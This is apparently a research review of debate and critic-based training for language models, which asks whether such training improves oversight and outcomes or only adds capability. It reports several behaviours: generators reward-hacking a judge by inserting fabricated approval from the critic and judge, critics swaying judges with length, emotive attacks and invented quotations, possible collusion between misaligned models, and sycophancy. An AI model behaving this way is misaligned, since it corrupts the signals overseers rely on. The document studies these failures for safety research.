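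The clearer solutions were also less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful generator solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss of accuracy by leaving the solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions for the judge. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time and the originals 57.0%, but nobody tested whether people found the rewritten ones easier to check. Both methods need an answer key for training, but debate is meant for training on tasks that don't have one.

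### Google DeepMind's training study

Most experiments on debate have measured whether it helps a judge reach better verdicts, not what happens when a generator spends a long time learning from those verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. On its own, the judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems, slightly more than the generator at the start of training, but the generator soon overtook it.

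The same model played generator and critic under different prompts, and training updated it in both roles. In each role, it could reason privately before writing. The judge saw the problem, the generator's solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure results, to simulate a task without one.

The judge gave eight sampled verdicts on each debate. If r is the share of votes for the generator, the generator gets a reward of r and the critic gets 1 − r. When six of the eight votes accept the solution, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If a sharper critique turned two of those six votes against the solution, each player would get 0.50. Averaging several votes gives a smoother reward than a single verdict, which would give each player either 1 or 0.

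Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training against the same judge without a critic. They also trained a generator directly on the answer key, to estimate the best result they could expect. Peak accuracy on the test problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with the answer key. To two decimal places, the share of the gap that debate recovered was

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

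This percentage is uncertain because its denominator depends on a single training run with the answer key. The share would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers also estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

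The difference after the peak is more important. Without a critic, the generator's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, the usual sign of reward hacking, but with debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't tell when to stop training. They need a method that doesn't lose accuracy as training continues.

The judge also stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability by the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Without a critic, this correlation declined steadily.

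Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Both changes would also slow reward hacking. They don't obviously explain why accuracy peaked higher, but a run without a critic at the lower learning rate would have made the comparison cleaner.

The outputs are better evidence that the critic changed what the generator learned. Without a critic, the generator learned to add text imitating a judge or an opponent who had found no fault with its solution. About 90% of its outputs contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the question is how many typing orders are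 possible for the letters left after lunch. The generator wrongly assumed that the last letter had not yet arrived and answered 128 instead of 704. It added made-up approval from the critic and the judge, and the judge accepted the answer.

The generator trained with debate did not pick up these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one case, it had to minimise an expression given that a cubic equation had three positive roots. It chose a value by checking the equation's derivative instead of the equation itself. The critic pointed out that at this value the cubic has only one real root, so the proposed minimum can't occur, and the judge rejected the answer.

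In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they keep only the generator's first answer at deployment. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie as long as the generator becomes more accurate. They are more cautious about running debates between untrusted models after training, because two copies of a misaligned model could work together to fool the judge.

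### Stopping the critic from exploiting the judge

The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy collapsed in such runs. They attribute part of the critic's advantage to moving second, since the critic can fit its attack to the solution while the generator has to prepare for any attack.

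Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted reward for going over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar with all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had suggested short statements to protect against debaters that manipulate the judge. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and without the explanation the judge will reward the error.

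Even with the limits, the critic did not follow its prompt, which told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, because conceding brought almost no reward. Prompting it instead to make the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour. Some of its objections identified steps that the generator had skipped. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers, and these won an occasional vote but rarely a majority.

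Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training on the answer key could make the critic more useful. They froze the generator and trained only the critic. The critic learned to judge solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for judging them correctly itself, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for leading the frozen judge to the correct verdict. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between detecting flaws and explaining them.

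### Weaker judges and dishonest players

A judge that can't solve the problems itself has to rely more on the debate. The researchers created one by switching off the judge's reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the generator very quickly learned to fool this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy. Letting the generator reply to the critique slowed it further, and accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a single critique. The reply did not help the ordinary judge.

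The debates that produced this improvement were poor. The critic invented quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator responded with accusations and text in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after the generator replied.

In another test, the researchers prompted the generator to give a convincing wrong answer. Training overcame this instruction with or without a critic. With the ordinary judge, accuracy started low but peaked at about the same level as in the corresponding normal run, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. When the researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge did worse, but the generator's peak accuracy was roughly the same. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a bad instruction is probably easier to train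 away than a bad goal the model has learned.

### Debate between finished models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested, without changing any model's weights, whether a critic helps a weaker judge label answers correctly. The generator solved a problem, and the critic, which was the same model under another prompt, said whether it agreed and why. Both then argued for two rounds before the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the generator defending its own answer.

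They scored the judge by computing F1 separately for right and wrong answers and averaging the two. This penalises a judge that always agrees. When a judge accepted every answer from a generator that was right 60.8% of the time, its accuracy was also 60.8%, but its score was 37.8 out of 100.

The table gives the change in this score when the judge was given a debate instead of a one-sided defence. The last two columns cover only the transcripts the researchers reviewed, and give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the answer itself. The code tasks are programming contest problems, and the logic tasks are ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must infer a rule from coloured grids.

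| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checks, defence only | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

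The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. The experiments with faulty checkers suggested that accepting fewer wrong answers helps training more than rejecting fewer right ones.

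Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic's opinion to read. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed together.

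One critique provided nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as judges that read the whole debate, and they reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer who uses debate to label answers can therefore leave out the later rounds.

### What mathematics added

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three mathematics pairings in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, bringing their total to eight. They report that debate beat a one-sided defence in five of the eight. The new results also show that the measured benefit of debate depends heavily on what it is compared with. The table gives the judge's score out of 100.

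| Generator and critic / judge | Full debate | Answer and defence | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 69.0 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 74.6 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 |

In the gpt-oss pairing, debate did better than a one-sided defence, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer. Hearing a one-sided defence made judges agree with wrong answers more often, so part of debate's apparent benefit came from undoing that harm. The last column is the better comparison for training because the judge in ordinary RLAIF sees only the answer. Debate was clearly ahead on that comparison in four of the eight pairings.

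The update also casts doubt on how much checking the judges did. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because questions that mislead the critic are also harder for the judge. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the judge adopting the opinion of the critic, which is the better classifier. If so, the developer could get a similar result by using the critic as the judge.

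That would be risky in training, because a critic that gains from rejection stops giving its honest opinion. A commenter on the update objected that its critic is free to agree with the generator, so it isn't an adversary and is closer to a grading aid. The same commenter worried that the scoring method might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which was 2.5 to 10.9 points higher than with a one-sided defence in the five successful pairings. The objection about the critic still stands, so these results measure the benefit of a sincere second opinion. The DeepMind study tests how much of that benefit remains when the critic is trying to win.

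### When the judge gets worse and the generator gets better

Kenton and colleagues contrast their study with a concurrent experiment that also trained both players on mathematics. In that experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played both roles. It could already solve most of the problems, so the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The generator became more accurate, and with a weak 8-billion-parameter judge it did better than a generator trained without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a longer version of the game, the critic sometimes agreed at first and then attacked the solution in its final statement, when the generator could no longer reply.

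A generator can improve while its judge gets less accurate because, as in the earlier analysis of scoring errors, what it learns depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 75% of the time. The judge is then 80% accurate. If a harsh critic lowers both acceptance rates by 40 points, to 50% and 10%, the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. But a right answer still earns 0.4 more than a wrong one on average, so training favors right answers as strongly as before.

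This stops working when the critic becomes too persuasive. If the judge accepts only 2% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, the difference is so small that the generator has little to learn from. DeepMind's runs without a word limit probably failed this way. Both studies therefore indicate that an unrestricted critic will learn to exploit the judge. They differ on whether a judge's reliability survives the training, probably because DeepMind had a stronger judge, harder problems and a limit on the critic's words. The concurrent results come from one random seed per condition, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

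### Whether the critic needs training

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn along with the generator. Another experiment from 2026 suggests the opposite.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection as a lower-compute substitute for training. It sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which takes more than 52,000 model calls per question. Selecting the solution that the judge rates highest out of n imitates a generator trained to get high ratings from the judge, and a larger n imitates more training. Selecting the most damaging critiques imitates a trained critic. In the main tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both generator and critic, and the judge was a 35-billion-parameter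 Qwen model.

On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect and also helped with formal proofs in the Lean language. Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks (programming, Lean proofs and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles), so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough. Letting the generator reply helped on programming and ARC-AGI-1 but hurt on Lean proofs, where extra thinking by the generator helped more than debate.

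Best-of-N selection doesn't test the main reason to expect a frozen critic to fail, because it can choose only from answers the original model already gives. If a trick that fools both critic and judge appears in one answer in 10,000, a set of 20 answers will include it only 0.2% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the first success makes the trick slightly more likely, and thousands of further steps can make it routine. A frozen critic may keep missing the trick, whereas a critic that is still being trained can learn to point it out. The earlier experiments on stale critics found a similar decline when the generator changed and the critic did not.

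Neither result is firm. DeepMind gives few details of its runs with frozen critics. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covers only 28 questions, and its estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, so it could have missed a small benefit from better critiques. Arcadia's debaters also had no private reasoning, so a critic often listed several false objections before it found the real flaw. By then, the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

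The experiments also differ on whether a reply to the critique helps. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit, but their critic was sincere, so the generator had less to correct. DeepMind's critic was hostile, and a reply helped only when the judge was too weak to recognize a misleading critique without one. A developer who trains with debate could start with one critique and add a reply if the judge begins to reject correct answers.

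### Whether the argument or the restraint does the work

An opponent could make training more stable by making the judge harder to exploit, even without exposing lies. A 2026 version of the original image experiment tried to separate the two effects. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 squares and named what the image showed. The players were search algorithms that could find the best moves exactly, so the results did not depend on how well a model had learned to debate. The researchers used six versions of three image collections.

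Irving and colleagues had compared debate with showing the judge random pixels. The newer experiment added a single player that picks an answer and then reveals the squares that best support it. With a frozen judge, this player's answers became less accurate as it searched harder, because it found unusual combinations of squares that fooled the judge. Accuracy fell by 3 to 23 points, depending on the images. Adding an opponent that chose half of the squares prevented most of this decline. At full search strength, debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than the single player.

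But debate was never more than 2.9 points more accurate than a method with no players, which averaged the frozen judge's predictions over every possible set of four squares. Debate also lost its advantage over the single player when the researchers trained the judge on the evidence that each game produced. On handwritten digits, for example, a trained judge that was given the player's claim reached 94.4% accuracy with one player and 94.1% with the best form of debate. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the first player from choosing misleading evidence.

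This may be specific to images. Four random squares give some information about what a picture shows, so averaging over them works well, but four random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it. The players also couldn't explain anything, whereas in mathematics a critic can do a calculation that the judge would not have done, as it did with the cubic equation.

The result still suggests a control that the DeepMind study lacks, which is to train a generator against several different judges, with no critic and at the same learning rate as the debate runs. Eight votes from one judge average out its random errors but not the weaknesses they share. The control would show how much of the improvement came from the critic's arguments.

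## Testing whether training with a critic improved outcomes or only added capability

Most experiments on training with critics report how many tasks the generator solves afterwards. Some of the researchers also hope that the trained model will be safer or easier to trust, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### Two claims

Training with a critic improves capability if the model solves more tasks. It improves outcomes if people who use the model encounter fewer harmful or hidden errors and its behaviour is closer to what they want. A hidden error is a wrong answer that nobody notices before acting on it.

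If A is the model's accuracy and d is the share of its wrong answers that users notice in time, the share of all answers that contain a hidden error is

(1 − A)(1 − d)

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and users notice three-quarters of its errors. Out of 100 answers, 10 contain an error that users miss. Training then raises accuracy to 75%, but the remaining errors are more plausible and users notice only 40% of them. Now users miss errors in 15 answers out of 100. The benchmark score has still risen by 15 points, because it measures accuracy (A) and not the share of errors that users notice (d).

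A model can also give better first answers without responding any better to criticism. Xu and colleagues call it sycophancy when a model gives up a right answer after someone comments on it. They compare training methods on first-answer accuracy, corrections, sycophantic changes and final accuracy, because corrections and sycophantic changes can cancel out in final accuracy.

Training with a critic sometimes both adds capability and improves outcomes. Song and colleagues found that a model trained on route-finding puzzles by ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck answering "infeasible" to every puzzle. Critiques that pointed to an open square helped it stop doing this. The model solved more puzzles and no longer reported that there was no route when one existed. The score alone would not distinguish this result from a model that had learned to find routes but made one up whenever none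 existed.

### The basic design

The simplest test trains a model with the critic, keeps a copy that had no such training, and tests both models with and without the critic. This gives four scores:

- **N:** neither training with the critic nor the critic at deployment
- **D:** the critic at deployment only
- **T:** training with the critic only
- **B:** both

Let N and D be the original model's performance without and with a critic at deployment, and let T and B be the same measures for the model trained with a critic. D − N is what the critic adds to the original model at deployment, and B − T is what it still adds after training. T − N is the gain from training, but some of that gain might come from further training on the same questions, even without a critic. The design therefore needs a control model trained the same way without a critic. If C is the control's performance without a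 critic at deployment, T − C is the critic's contribution to training.

If B − T is close to zero, the generator may have learned everything the critic could teach it. But the same result would appear if the critic couldn't detect the remaining errors, and the four scores can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### The 2024 experiment on mathematics

Xi and colleagues ran this experiment, including the control, on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Their generator was Llama3-8B, which is now old and weak, so the pattern of results matters more than the scores.

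The researchers needed critiques to train the critic on, so they first collected flawed solutions in three ways: sampling from the generator until it made a mistake, taking a correct solution and making the sampling more random from some step onwards, and having the model insert a specified kind of mistake. GPT-4o then wrote the critiques. They gave it a reference solution for the first kind, a reference solution and the likely location of the error for the second, and details of the mistake for the third. For correct solutions, they gave it no help and kept only the critiques that approved every step.

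The researchers filtered the critiques of flawed solutions by having the generator revise each solution ten times using the critique. They kept the critique if more than 30% of the revisions were correct. Requiring only one correct revision in ten would have let through critiques that the generator ignored while fixing the problem by itself. The final set had 76,321 critiques, and crowdworkers who checked random samples judged 1.2% to be low quality. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter critic on this set. They also used about 8,000 revisions written by GPT-4 to teach the generator to apply critiques.

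In each of three training rounds, the generator wrote several solutions to every training question, and the researchers checked them against the answer key. Correct solutions went into the training set. The critic critiqued the wrong ones, the generator revised them, and any correct revisions were added to the set. The researchers ended each round by fine-tuning the original model on the collected solutions. The control used the same loop without the critic. Such a loop tends to collect many solutions to easy questions and few to hard ones, and the imbalance grows each round. The critic counteracted this by helping the generator solve questions it usually failed.

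The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, with critic | MATH, alone | MATH, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 54.8 | 63.3 | 17.2 | 24.3 |
| Self-improvement without a critic | 64.6 | 70.2 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| Self-improvement with the critic | 75.5 | 75.8 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

Training with the critic raised accuracy by 20.7 points on GSM8K and 14.1 on MATH. The control gained 9.8 and 3.0 points, so the critic itself added about 11 points on each benchmark, more than the 8.5 and 7.1 points it added at deployment.

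The comparison favours training in two ways. First, training used an answer key to determine which solutions needed revising and which revisions to keep, so the critic could not spoil a right answer. At deployment, the critic had to judge every answer by itself. Second, each wrong solution in the critic's training loop led to further critiques and revisions, and the control had no equivalent to this extra computation. When Xi and colleagues stopped giving hard questions extra computation, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 70.1% on GSM8K and from 31.3% to 27.9% on MATH. Roughly half of the critic's advantage on GSM8K and a third on MATH therefore depended on where the computation went. A control that used the same amount of computation for extra attempts at hard questions would have shown how much of that advantage required a critic.

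Some of the skill may also have come from GPT-4o, through the critic it taught.

The experiment tested only whether training with a critic added capability. The generator was trained to match an answer key, and the critic helped it match the key more often. Xi and colleagues did not measure whether the remaining errors were easier or harder to notice, or how the model behaved outside mathematics.

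### Why the critic stopped helping

After training, the critic added only 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on MATH. Xi and colleagues suggest that training had distilled the critic into the generator, but the accounting rule for fix and break rates offers a simpler explanation.

The paper reports the critic's "helpfulness", defined as its ability to give feedback that lets the generator correct a wrong solution, as 31.0% on GSM8K and 16.2% on MATH. If these are fix rates (the share of wrong answers corrected), we can calculate the break rates (the share of right answers spoiled) from the change in accuracy. On GSM8K, fixing 31.0% of the wrong answers would have added 14.0 points, but accuracy rose by only 8.5. Revision must have lost the other 5.5 points by spoiling about 10% of the right answers. The same calculation gives a break rate of about 37% on MATH.

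A critic with these rates breaks even at

0.310 / (0.310 + 0.101) ≈ 75.5% on GSM8K

0.162 / (0.162 + 0.370) ≈ 30.5% on MATH

The trained generator's accuracy was 75.5% and 31.3%. If the rates stayed the same, any generator that accurate would gain almost nothing from this critic, regardless of how the generator had been trained.

The rule also fits the control reasonably well. It predicts that the critic would add 4.5 points on GSM8K and 5.5 on MATH, and the measured gains were 5.6 and 6.8. The rates probably changed somewhat during training, since the remaining errors were harder to fix and the generator may have become less likely to change right answers. Measuring both rates again on the trained generator would show whether they changed. A lower fix rate would mean that the remaining errors were harder for the critic to find or for the generator to repair.

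A better critic might have kept helping. Xi and colleagues also trained one with 70 billion parameters, and its reported figures imply break-even points of about 91% and 57%. Even the small critic helped a little when the trained generator answered each question five times and took a majority vote. It raised accuracy from 80.1% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 35.1% to 36.8% on MATH, but required ten more calls per question.

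The critic's benefit at deployment does not have to shrink if the critic keeps learning. Li and colleagues updated the critic alongside the generator in the ECHO experiments, and the critic's advantage over a plain second attempt was larger late in training than earlier.

### Stronger controls

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested the 2024 training method on newer models. The models were trained on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested without a critic. Accuracy, in per cent, is averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and three in science and general reasoning.

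| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.16 | 50.34 |
| Fine-tuning on own correct answers | 32.09 | 52.30 |
| Fine-tuning with critique-guided revisions (the 2024 method) | 33.58 | 53.13 |
| RL without a critic | 39.58 | 61.24 |
| RL with feedback modelling | 39.13 | 62.78 |
| MulFeRL | 46.26 | 68.36 |

Adding the critic to fine-tuning improved one model by only 1.5 points and the other by 0.8, compared with about 11 in the original experiment. Reinforcement learning using only the answer key did far better than fine-tuning with a critic. A critic can therefore look valuable in one experiment simply because the control used a weak training method.

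Feedback modelling also did worse here than in Song and colleagues' own tests, where the largest gains came on puzzles much like those in training. It scored slightly below ordinary RL on one model and 1.5 points above it on the other.

MulFeRL beat ordinary RL by about 7 points on both models. It uses the critic only when all eight of the generator's attempts at a question have failed, since the generator can't learn from right-or-wrong scores when every attempt gets the same one. The critic summarises what went wrong, the generator tries another eight times, and the model learns only if some of the new attempts match the answer key. If two rounds of advice fail, MulFeRL skips the question.

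The same experiments help separate new skill from skill the generator already had. GPT-4o wrote the critiques for the results above. When a frozen copy of the untrained Qwen3-4B wrote them instead, the trained model reached 65.62%, keeping about 60% of the gain over ordinary RL. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on a stronger model's knowledge, but the critic still had to be reasonably good. Critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 61.32%, no better than ordinary RL.

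Practice at judging answers can improve a model's own answers. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) describes a model trained by RL to choose the better of two responses to a question about an image. The training used about 40,000 such pairs but left out GPT's written explanations, so that the model would not simply copy GPT's judgements. The model also became better at answering questions. This complicates any experiment in which one model learns to be both generator and critic, as in Google DeepMind's debate study. The generator might improve because it has practised criticism, even if the critiques did not make the reward more accurate. A control could give the model the same practice at criticism but compute the generator's reward without the critiques.

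Training can also weaken abilities that scores on the trained task don't measure. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) measures both what a model acquires from training on feedback and what it retains of its earlier abilities. With the best settings and feedback it wrote itself, the model acquired as much as it did with the best ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss in retention.

One task in that work required arithmetic in base 9. GPT-5 mini had trouble adopting this convention when it wrote the feedback, so its reasoning became much longer, and the researchers dropped those runs because of the cost and the small gains. An outside critic judges answers by its own standard. If people want something unusual, training on its critiques could move the generator away from what they want without changing its scores on ordinary benchmarks.

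### A weak critic and a stronger generator

Whether a critic improves outcomes matters most when it supervises a model more capable than itself, because people may be in that position with future systems. Jin and colleagues tested this case with small models. They first ran a weak critic at deployment, then distilled the effect of its critiques into the generator.

At deployment, critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter generator's accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to 72.1% with a single answer per question. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the gain was only 1.5 points. In another pairing, the critic solved 24 of 60 competition mathematics problems by itself, and its critiques raised the generator's score from 43 to 45, which is too small a gain to show a reliable benefit.

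Jin and colleagues used 2,500 instruction-following examples to fine-tune the critic and another 2,500 to train the generator with the critic's feedback. The trained generator then averaged 68.7% accuracy on IFEval without the critic. This improvement was about two-thirds of the gain from using the critic at deployment, and the trained generator needed only one model call per answer instead of three.

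The science result was less stable. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 129 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set and tested it on 121 others. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the sixth pass through the data, but ended at 39.3% after the tenth. Picking the best of ten fluctuating results exaggerates the improvement when the same questions are used to pick the result and measure the gain. Accuracy averaged 40.5% over the ten passes, a gain of 2.3 points.

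Jin and colleagues describe instruction-following as alignment and present their method as a form of scalable oversight, meaning supervision that still works when a model's outputs are too hard for its supervisors to judge. But the method still needed a separate correctness check to filter the critiques. The experiment also had no control trained on the same examples without critiques, which matters on IFEval because much of the deployment gain there had also appeared with deliberately bad critiques. It omits the trained generator's score with the critic present and does not measure honesty or harm.

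*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose improvements to machine-learning programs, using a frozen critic's scores as the reward and no results from running the programs. The model improved over up to 160 training steps, most clearly on tasks that involve generating graphs. Averaging more of the critic's judgements made the reward more reliable, though there was little benefit beyond 16. The outcome tests are the programs' measured results, which the critic cannot influence. However, 160 steps may not be enough for the generator to find the critic's weaknesses. In the experiments with rubrics, the generator trained with a weak scorer improved until step 200 and only then got worse.

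### The argument over capability

Researchers who train with critics say that supervision has to keep pace with the models. A person who grades answers without help will reward errors they miss, and more capable models can make errors that are harder to notice. If checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, a critic extends what the same person can supervise. Saunders and colleagues built their summary critic for this purpose, and Jin and colleagues argue that even a weak critic can help because it only has to suggest a direction without misleading the generator. The best support comes from DeepMind's debate study, in which the generator trained with a critic kept its accuracy while the one trained without one learned to fool the judge.

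The opposing argument is that such training mainly makes models more capable. In one version, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out in *Safetywashing*, developers of very advanced models will run out of people who can label the training data, so they will need better feedback to make further progress. On this view, work on scalable oversight removes that obstacle and is therefore capability research for a later stage. Ren and colleagues consider this argument too intuitive to rely on, along with the argument that oversight is necessary by definition. They tried to settle such questions with measurements.

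One study gave 26 chat models capability scores based on a dozen common benchmarks, then checked how closely their results on safety benchmarks followed those scores. GPQA, which researchers often use to study oversight, had a correlation of 77.7% with capability, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. GSM8K and MATH, the two benchmarks in the 2024 critic experiment, were part of the capability score itself. By this standard, better results on any of the three are evidence of little besides greater capability.

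That leaves open whether the training also improved outcomes. A correlation across many models does not show what one training method does to one model. For example, Ren and colleagues report that the Brier score, a common measure that combines calibration with accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across models. This makes it misleading for ranking models by calibration, but it can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model.

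People had a similar dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, who had worked on the method at OpenAI, argued that safety research usually accounts for a small part of total capability progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed up that progress. One commenter replied that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, and that this success had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI.

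The exchange turned a disagreement of principle between Christiano and the commenter into one about the size of the effect. The commenter put total investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra amount was 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano accepted that as plausible and guessed that it would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The commenter guessed that the money might count for three to five times as much, because more of it would go directly towards advanced AI.

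Another commenter argued that the safety researchers had achieved nothing if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and had sped up capability if not. The reply was that doing something sooner or differently can matter, and that the harm from speeding up capability has to be weighed against the benefit. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* also lists "capabilities externalities", or side effects on capability, as a problem with the method, and warns that RL could raise capability much further.

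Others would prefer to keep the critic for deployment. A generator trained without the critic has not learned from it which flaws the critic misses, so the critic remains a more independent check. The closest argument in *Safetywashing* is that robust monitors could do much of the work intended for scalable oversight, for example by scanning a very capable model's code for subtle malicious changes. Ren and colleagues report this argument without endorsing it. Trębacz and colleagues also advise using separate checkers, though for a different reason. However, a critic used only at deployment does not improve the model's first answer, and it must judge correctly in every case that matters.

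Much of this disagreement depends on what else could supply the reward. Where an answer key exists, as in the 2024 experiment and in MulFeRL, the generator learns to match the key, and the critic helps it succeed more often. That is a gain in capability almost by definition. Where there is no key, the critic can change what the generator learns to aim for, by exposing answers that would otherwise have been rewarded for looking right. The claim that training with a critic improves outcomes is much more plausible for these tasks, but it is also hardest to test on them. In Constitutional AI, for example, crowdworkers found the trained assistant less harmful, but written critiques made no noticeable difference to the large models' revisions.

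### A test protocol

To test whether training with a critic improved outcomes, a developer can start with three copies of the same model: one with no further training, one trained without a critic, and one trained with a critic. The two trained copies use the same questions and training method, preferably the best method available, since *MulFeRL* showed how much a weak control can exaggerate the critic's benefit. The developer tests each copy alone, with a second attempt but no critique, with the training critic, and with a held-out critic.

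The control should get as much computation as the version trained with a critic, including what the critic itself used. *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains search agents, says a critic the same size as the agent adds almost no training time, but in its 3-billion-parameter runs each step took 79.5 seconds instead of 68.4, or 16% longer. With a 30-billion-parameter critic, each step took 30% longer. The control could use that time for more attempts at the questions it fails. At deployment, critique and revision should be compared with a majority vote over three independent answers.

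The developer should grade answers against ground truth wherever it exists, and should not use the final test questions to choose when to stop training. Without ground truth, the developer needs people or a held-out critic whose judgements did not influence the reward.

The developer should measure behaviour that does not automatically improve with capability. Ren and colleagues found two promising candidates. Sycophancy tended to get worse in more capable models, so a reduction is unlikely to be a side effect of added capability. RMS calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. These correlations come from models available in 2024 and need checking on current ones. Tests of harm should record how serious each error is, because a single wrong drug dose may matter more than several wrong dates.

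A model trained with a critic will often be more accurate than the control, which makes their honesty hard to compare. One solution is to test an earlier checkpoint of the critic-trained model, from when its accuracy matched the control's. If that checkpoint is better calibrated or less sycophantic than the control, greater accuracy cannot be the reason.

To estimate d, the share of remaining errors that people notice, the developer mixes wrong answers from both trained models with right ones. Reviewers look for mistakes within a fixed time, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The comparison should use questions that both models got wrong, because a more accurate model fails mostly on hard questions, where errors are harder to spot. The developer can use the right answers to check whether reviewers have become better at finding errors or just more suspicious.

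This is the most expensive part. Suppose reviewers notice 60% of the control's errors and the developer wants to detect a fall to 50%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the test needs about

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

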